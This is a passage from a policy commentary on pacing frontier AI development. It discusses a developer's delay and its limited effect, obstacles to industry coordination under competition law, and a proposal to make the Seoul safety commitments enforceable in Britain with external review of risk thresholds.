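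The delay also shows how little one company can achieve alone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller research at Anthropic continued, as did work at its competitors. Anthropic says it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing development. Companies could try to coordinate by contract, but competition law may restrict agreements between rivals to hold back products, and nobody could force a developer to sign.

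Ritchie would start by making the Seoul promises enforceable in Britain. Companies that accepted the terms in 2024 can hardly call them unworkable now. But under those promises each company sets its own thresholds, a weakness they share with SB 53, so Parliament would also have to give somebody outside the company the power to reject a threshold that was too lax.
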